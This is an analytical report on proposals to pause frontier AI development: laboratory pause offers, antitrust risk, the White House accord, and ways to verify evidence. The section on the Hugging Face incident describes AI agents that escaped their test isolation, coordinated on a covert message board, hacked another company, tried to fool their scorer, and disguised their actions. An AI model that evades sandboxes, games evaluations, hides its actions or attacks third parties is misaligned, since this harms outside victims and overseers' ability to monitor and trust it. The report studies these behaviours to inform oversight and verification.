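Favaro and Clark used Anthropic's own records to argue that AI was already speeding up AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 managed roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark admitted that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude was still much worse than people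 at choosing which problems to work on. Even so, they thought that an AI able to build its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

They concluded that the world should have the option of a pause. "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", they wrote, if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to verify it. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

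Anthropic's word "expect" is weaker than "promise", but the bigger difficulty is that nobody can yet hold the company to its offer, because the checking systems do not exist. Anthropic said it would help to develop them. Favaro and Clark think this will be harder than most arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and a laboratory that cheated could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

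Even if every laboratory sincerely made the same conditional offer, they could all carry on, each waiting for the rest to stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and others that describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each thinks it is in its own interest not to. He believes the 2023 open letter failed because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. To end the wait, somebody has to set the terms on which all of them stop and confirm that they have done so.

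### Does Anthropic still want a pause?

Next, in July, employees of four American laboratories appealed to the US government in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, perhaps because they doubted that their employers could manage a slowdown alone.

In September the heads of two of those companies adopted the letter's phrase. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

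Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither company could carry out the other two steps alone.

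By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation, which he argues is the only way to secure compliance across the industry. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

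In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with the June offer, in which his company said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause and that it expected to join one. Yet he presents his objection as a view he has held all along.

Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear if China verifiably stopped too, as Anthropic's June conditions would require. A temporary pause would only delay the benefits. His belief that AI can be built safely is the hardest to reconcile with the offer, because someone who holds it may see little need for a pause even if everyone joins.

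thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, a question that he credits to another blogger, Scott Alexander. He presumes that the answer is no. A negotiator should also ask about a temporary pause, since that is what Anthropic offered. Until the company answers, it would be safer to count it as a supporter of slower development that might accept a short joint stop than as a supporter of a ten-year halt.

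Amodei makes one promise that does not depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, he writes, "we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out. The promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders would have no way of knowing when it applied.

### What the other laboratories have said

OpenAI's statement of 30 November is closer to a pause than it first appears. A laboratory that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards would have to wait, with no fixed end date. OpenAI suggests judging the first threshold mainly by whether people can still monitor the model.

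The company links this to shared standards, so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones. It does not say who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a laboratory that went ahead without them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They say every laboratory should be willing to make this commitment, but without a test for when control is at risk, nobody could show that a company had broken it.

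OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, backed by an international authority that could inspect the largest projects. It suggested that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of such a system first and that countries could follow. Three and a half years later, Altman and Brockman are still proposing shared limits, but no binding annual limit exists.

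Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said Amodei's September essay pointed towards the "right path forward". In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. This goes further than a general call for caution because it makes a particular institution responsible for coordination. Google would still have to say whether it would stop if that institution told it to.

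Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He also wants competitors to have access to one another's models before release so that they can look for security risks. Such reviews could make rivals less suspicious of each other, but a reviewer with no power to delay a release could only warn of the risks it found. International Business Times notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity, so Musk, though a competitor, has something to gain from good relations with the company.

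Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the White House accord of September "a significant positive step" because companies had committed to controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He did not mention slower development in that post. A negotiator can therefore infer that Meta accepts outside checks in principle, but not whether it would accept a limit on training.

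The Chinese developers' joint commitments of December 2024 contain no conditional offer to pause. They also set no red lines, so outsiders cannot tell when the signatories might stop. A negotiator would have to put Anthropic's conditions to the Chinese developers directly, and probably to Beijing as well. Without their agreement, an American laboratory could truthfully say that its condition about other countries had not been met.

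### Why antitrust law makes a joint pause risky

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed among themselves to stop training for six months, someone could sue them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example.

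Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that a coordinated pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. In an antitrust case, a court might never consider whether those products were dangerous.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not escape the law by claiming to be an exception.

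Frontier AI may be different because, as Felstead notes, the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. A judge could find this persuasive, particularly if a failed safety test had triggered the pause and outsiders were monitoring it. But a company's lawyers have to consider that even a winning case could take years, and that antitrust damages are three times the plaintiff's loss. Customers could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had decided not to.

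How much risk the companies run depends on how they arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme in which laboratories test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when researchers have investigated the problem and the model meets defined safety thresholds. Felstead compares several ways of setting this up:

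- **Separate decisions.** Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. This carries little legal risk because the companies have agreed on nothing.
- **A shared auditor.** Each laboratory signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
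- **A formal agreement.** The laboratories promise one another that they will pause. This is the riskiest arrangement because a court could treat it as a plain restriction on output.

A pause becomes easier to attack in court as it becomes more likely to work. Firm promises, duties to notify rivals, inspections and consequences for cheating all make it harder for a laboratory to continue in secret. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and establish its exact terms.

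The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidelines that explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. By June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would prevent customers or states from suing.

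A law would be much more secure. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei also has doubts about the speed of politics. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

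Competing laboratories may lobby together for a law that requires a pause. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act generally does not prohibit companies from jointly petitioning the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. The laboratories therefore face far less legal risk in asking Congress for a compulsory pause than in arranging a voluntary one.

Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. The industry is already concentrated, and rivals who met to discuss safety could also use the meeting to divide up customers or delay cheaper products. A narrow exemption could cover the pause and the inspections while leaving prices and sales under ordinary antitrust law. It would matter most for an early pause among companies, since a treaty that Congress had put into American law would legally require them to stop.

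### Reasons to doubt the offers, and the companies' replies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and in June it made a weaker offer, to pause if others did. Favaro and Clark argue that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads without improving how society makes decisions. That argument is reasonable, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the original pledge. The company could change its mind again and withdraw the new offer.

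The timing also made critics suspicious. Fortune (2026) observed that the June offer came as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, prepared to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the offer a rhetorical move tied to the sale. According to Outlook Business, he thought Anthropic wanted a public discussion of a pause but did not intend to carry one out. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that Anthropic warned of disaster, raced ahead anyway and then wanted the government to save everyone from Anthropic itself.

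Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Eleven days later Amodei announced that it had delayed its next main training run. The delay counts against the claim that Anthropic's warnings were only marketing for the sale, because the sale was over and the company was giving something up. But a delay of about six weeks is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a joint pause put a year's growth at risk.

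Public shareholders could make a long pause harder to accept. Investors who bought shares expecting rapid growth will lose money if growth slows, and they can sell their shares or press for new directors. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. American securities law lets investors sue companies that mislead them, so the listing may even help hold Anthropic to a definite promise, though much less to a phrase such as "we expect that we would".

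OpenAI has stayed private for now. Altman said in September that a share sale this year would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. The delay was a smaller sacrifice than it may sound, because waiting until 2027 was already possible. International Business Times reports that the company's chief financial officer had told employees the previous month that a listing could come as early as that year. When Altman called for limits in November, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) responded with a joke implying that he was in a position to act himself.

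Others accuse the laboratories of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect its established firms. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic manufacturers to enter the market. It argues that letting the federal government block models that fail safety tests would especially hurt developers of open models, who compete with Anthropic by giving away much of what it sells.

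Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that careful companies can lead others to be more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. However, Business Standard reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Another employee, Jon Benton, left around the same time and said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

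Anthropic's legislative requests are mixed evidence of its motives. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from passing stricter rules, and he does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An established company that only wanted to protect itself would normally ask for the reverse. But Amodei also supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips. These would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and burden Anthropic comparatively little.

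A pause could protect the leading laboratories even if they proposed it for good reasons. If everyone stopped at today's frontier, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep the best models and smaller companies could not overtake them. A high capability threshold would reduce the burden on newcomers at first. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to work below such a threshold without licences or audits. But smaller developers would eventually reach the threshold, and the rule would then keep them from competing with the companies that had arrived first. Negotiators could partly address this problem by having people with no stake in the laboratories set the threshold, and by requiring the leaders to share safety methods with everyone below it.

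Regulatory capture would make a particular rule worse, but it would not show that the danger was imaginary. Laboratory leaders who sincerely believe in the danger still have a conflict of interest. A negotiator does not need to decide whether Amodei or Altman means what he says if the agreement would hold either way.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, representatives of five American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is not about a pause, and Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

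The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make an independent assessment, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

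Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Each signatory can also meet the terms in its own way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two laboratories could therefore both pass their audits after very different examinations, and a rival would learn little from either result about whether it could safely slow down.

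None of the four layers requires a company to stop training. If an auditor found that a half-trained model had broken into another company's network, the board committee would have to ensure that the laboratory dealt with the problem, but training could continue while engineers worked on it. The promise about unintended hacking is the most demanding part of the accord because outsiders can sometimes see when a company has broken it, but the accord contains no penalty for doing so.

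The list of signatories also has gaps. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. All three companies supply computing power that a pause might need to restrict. Nvidia signed, but the layers concern a company's own models, so it has no duties under them as a seller of chips.

Congress could still build on the accord, which includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories have promised to carry out the audits whether or not the law requires them, so Congress could make them mandatory without asking the companies to accept a new idea. It would have to add a duty to stop, because the companies have not agreed to one.

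### Trigger, duration, proof and penalty

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and must carry some consequence for a party that continues. The table compares the laboratories' texts with Alaga and Schuett's scheme on these points. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposes to use alongside other evaluations, measures how well a model predicts text.

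| Text | Trigger | Duration | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer | Other developers at the frontier stop too | Temporary, with no stated end | Checking systems that do not yet exist | None |
| OpenAI's November proposal | A model reaches a capability threshold | Until the developer shows sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other evaluations | None |
| White House accord | None for stopping | None | An outside auditor for each company | None |
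| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Until the model meets defined safety thresholds | The tests, run by a shared auditor in one version | Possible if the laboratories sign a binding agreement |

A usable trigger has to specify which danger starts the pause and which other companies must join. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" leaves room for argument about both, since a laboratory could always point to one more competitor that had not stopped. Anthropic could instead name the competitors, promising to stop 30 days after OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had made the same promise and an agreed inspector had confirmed that all of them were ready. Many treaties similarly take effect only when enough states have ratified them. A company could then sign first without falling behind, because its promise would have no effect until the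 others joined.

The parties also need to agree how the pause will end. They could set a date on which outside experts would decide whether a safety condition had been met, with a limit on the number of extensions. With a date alone, a laboratory could wait out the pause without making anything safer. Companies would be reluctant to accept a safety condition alone, because the parties might never agree that it had been met. Anthropic has said it will extend its current delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It will make that judgement itself, but in a joint pause rivals would want someone else to make it.

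Proof also has to come from outside the company. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, while keeping a separate policy for its own use. This is a reason for a negotiator to ask for evidence of what a laboratory is doing as well as copies of its rules, though it does not prove that either document is false.

The largest gap in the offers is the lack of penalties. A laboratory that breaks its promise may lose staff and customers, but the lead it gains could be worth more. A fine would have to be large enough to matter to a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars, and a court order to stop the training run would probably matter more. A laboratory could also write the duty to pause into its corporate charter, which managers normally cannot change without a shareholder vote. That would have made Anthropic's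 earlier pledge harder to drop, although shareholders who wanted faster growth might have voted to remove it.

Antitrust law makes it risky for the laboratories to put all these terms into a contract. Congress could instead pass them as a law that would require American developers to stop only once the president certified that China had imposed an equivalent limit on its own developers. The American companies would know that their domestic rivals had to stop on the same day, and Washington could show Beijing what China would get in return for agreeing.

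## Making evidence held by laboratories usable by other parties

If American laboratories had to stop only once the president certified that Chinese laboratories had stopped too, US officials would need evidence from inside Chinese companies. Beijing would want the same kind of evidence from American companies before making concessions. Much of this evidence is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it without the laboratory's consent.

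### What only the laboratories know

Five kinds of proprietary evidence matter most for a pause:

- **Unreleased models.** OpenAI, for example, did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Training plans.** The company knows when its next run will start, how much compute it will use and which methods will go into it.
- **Internal test results.** These include results that the company has decided not to publish.
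- **Incident records.** Laboratories keep logs of what their models did, often with the reasoning that the models wrote down along the way.
- **Research automation.** Only the company can measure how much faster its research goes with AI.

Negotiators would need this evidence to judge whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause and, during the pause, to know whether everyone has stopped. Evidence of danger can come from a single laboratory, because its rivals build similar models in similar ways, and experts can take a few weeks to examine it. But evidence of compliance has to come from every party for as long as the pause lasts.

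Evidence of compliance can reveal much less than evidence of danger. A laboratory may be able to show that it has kept to a training limit just by letting someone confirm how much computing it did, without saying what the computing was for. Showing that a model is dangerous may require the laboratory to explain what the model can do and how training produced those abilities. Some records are relevant to both danger and compliance. For example, a log showing that AI agents run most of a company's experiments is a reason for concern before a pause, and proof of a violation during a pause that forbids such work.

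Laboratories will want to hide any breach of an agreement, but they might either hide a model's dangers to protect a launch or advertise them to impress investors. A negotiator therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every laboratory understates the risk.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each published an argument for treating silence as bad news. They wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality, but the reasoning also applies to laboratories.

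Suppose that each laboratory knows how dangerous its newest model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It can prove its score or say nothing. If all the laboratories say nothing, a regulator will assume a score of 50, so a laboratory with a score of 20 gains by proving it. Once every laboratory below 50 has done this, silence implies a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average. A laboratory with a score of 60 now gains by proving its score too. This continues until only a laboratory with a score of 100 has no reason to speak, so the regulator can assume the worst about any laboratory that stays silent.

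This works only if disclosure does not harm the laboratory. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that the process stops early when disclosure helps competitors. Suppose that proving a score reveals a training method, and that losing the secret hurts the laboratory as much as *c* extra points of suspicion. If the laboratories above some score *t* stay silent, the regulator assumes that their average score is (*t* + 100)/2. A laboratory at *t* gains (*t* + 100)/2 − *t* by disclosing its score and loses *c*. Setting these equal gives *t* = 100 − 2*c*. If *c* is 20, every laboratory with a score above 60 stays silent, and if *c* is 50, no laboratory discloses.

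Real laboratories also differ in how valuable their secrets are. A company with a fairly safe model and an excellent training method might stay silent, while a company with a less safe model and no valuable secrets publishes everything. A regulator who assumed the worst about silence would then punish the company with the safer model.

Rivalry between states makes disclosure even riskier. A detailed demonstration that a model can break into banks would prove the danger, but a hostile intelligence service could also learn from it which model to steal and how to use it. A government might forbid a company to publish, and the company's silence would then not show what it would have chosen to do. Washington and Beijing both keep secrets, so if each treated every secret as an admission of guilt, each would immediately conclude that the other was guilty.

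The argument also requires two conditions that frontier AI often fails to meet. Outsiders must be able to check what a laboratory discloses, and they must know that it has something to disclose. A company can avoid running a test whose result it fears, or hold alarming records that it has not understood.

A laboratory loses less by disclosing its evidence if it shows it in confidence to someone who publishes only the conclusions. In the example above, reducing *c* from 20 to 5 would leave only the laboratories above 90 silent, and suspicion of them would be much more reasonable. Anthropic gives similar reasons for letting outsiders in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

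### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in environments meant to isolate most of them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around these barriers, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

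OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first improvised message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. An OpenAI team noticed such messages later that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

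The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but could not tell which model had caused them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

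Hugging Face had seen the attack but could not trace it, and OpenAI, which could have traced it, had not noticed it. A similar gap between states would be dangerous. If unidentified American AI agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could reasonably have spent those days suspecting an American intelligence service. Sharing incident records quickly would therefore be worthwhile even without a pause.

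On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company traced much of the behaviour to test tasks that its models could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

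Three outsiders published their own findings the same day: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

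In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. With access to the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That is a wider problem than copying the answers to one test, because an agent that learns how it is scored could undermine many tests, including those that a pause might rely on.

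The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They also had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset.

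OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. These are among the most important questions in deciding whether the world needs a pause. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that a leading laboratory can lose track of its own agents, but it does little to show how often this happens.

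The original plan was a two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators used about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. An inspection treaty that allowed only one short visit, with the host choosing the evidence, would probably produce a much poorer account.

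They also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. During a pause, inspectors could similarly check a random sample from one set of records against another set that the laboratory has supplied.

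In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately disguised some of their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, to analyse most of it. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not be sure that it hadn't misled them. Chinese inspectors at OpenAI and American inspectors at DeepSeek in Hangzhou would both be unlikely to accept an analysis of a laboratory's records by that laboratory's own model.

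OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text. It removed some details of how the main model was trained, citing intellectual property. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. The economists' argument fails in cases like this, where a description of the training might help other laboratories avoid the same behaviour but might also help them copy a valuable method.

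According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a thorough investigation would require letting outsiders run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. In August the investigators had the transcripts and the interviews but could not use the other methods.

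### Research-automation figures that point both ways

Evidence from a laboratory can support opposite conclusions even if all of it is true. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure. But the company has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

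These two findings are compatible. If the steps of a research project have to follow one another and AI reduces the time for 26% of the work to zero, the project still takes 74% as long as before, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the total time. Real research is more complicated, because experiments wait for chips, people have to check the results, and some of the work that AI leads might not have happened without it. But the example shows why automating a large share of the work can produce a modest gain in speed.

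Supporters and opponents of a pause could both use Anthropic's figures accurately. A supporter could cite the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months and argue that waiting for a doubling in speed would mean waiting too long. An opponent could reply that the doubling hasn't happened and that a company can raise the share by giving its AI more routine work.

The rate of change is the more worrying of the two, but it's too uncertain to trigger a pause by itself. The laboratories would need to agree on what counts as a unit of research and who rates it. OpenAI reports its automation as days of agent work per day of human work, while Anthropic reports a percentage, so the two figures can't be compared. Outside review has begun at one company, Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. If a pause depended on such a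 figure, reviewers would also have to check for changes in how the company classified its work, since a laboratory close to the limit could relabel some of it.

### Who should see the evidence

Each way of sharing evidence lets some people see the original records and gives everyone else a summary.

| Arrangement | Who sees the original records | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A small outside team inside the laboratory | Published findings, with some redactions |
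| Redacted risk reports | A reviewer with access to the full text | The shortened report and the reviewer's opinion |
| Government testing institutes | Officials of one state | Whatever that state decides to release |
| Joint US-China tests | Each side, for its own models | Shared methods and selected results |
| Neutral scientific panel | Scientists whom both governments accept | A common assessment of the danger |

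Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because their employee-like access lets them examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. If evaluators had been embedded at OpenAI in May, they could have asked about the agents' first messages while there was still time to act on them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without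 revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. A negotiator who hears that a laboratory has "independent evaluators" should ask what those evaluators may see and whether they can publish without permission.

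Even METR seems to have had to bargain for its terms. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

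A redacted risk report requires less access. The laboratory writes its own assessment, shows the full version to a reviewer and publishes a redacted one. When METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. The reviewer can then tell the public whether the redacted parts would change the conclusions. This works well when the company is honest but mistaken, and less well against deliberate deception, because the company chooses which documents exist for the reviewer to read.

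Reviewers can also combine evidence from several laboratories. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information about the risk from agents inside their own companies. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to stop, and it expected this to change substantially within months. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says none had editorial control. This is a good model for evidence of danger but would be a poor one for compliance, because a company could withhold the facts that showed a violation.

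Government institutes can handle information that neither a company nor a non-profit should publish. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the laboratories, and their findings can persuade their own governments. But neither Beijing nor Washington would have much reason to believe the other's agencies if they said their country's laboratories had stopped.

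Joint tests could make each side's results more credible to the other. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends that the United States and China discuss how to test for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. They should not share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He also wants the American government to consult developers so that officials don't accidentally give away secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

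The first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer thinks the prospects have improved because Chinese researchers now do similar work on extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the lab's results resembled his company's.

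The two governments could begin by running the same tests on a model that anyone can download and comparing the results, so neither would have to reveal its laboratories' unreleased models. If the results differed, the experts could work out why before the tests were used to judge anyone's compliance.

A neutral scientific panel could then interpret the results. The UN already has a scientific panel, but it cannot demand evidence from laboratories. Governments could require their laboratories to brief a few of its members in confidence, much as experts from both Cold War blocs met in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests. Such a panel would be too slow to catch a secret training run. It would be most useful for establishing a shared view of the danger before negotiations, or for deciding whether the conditions for ending a pause had been met.

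### Independence and leaks

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and pays some of them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The company admitted that there is no settled system for funding such work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

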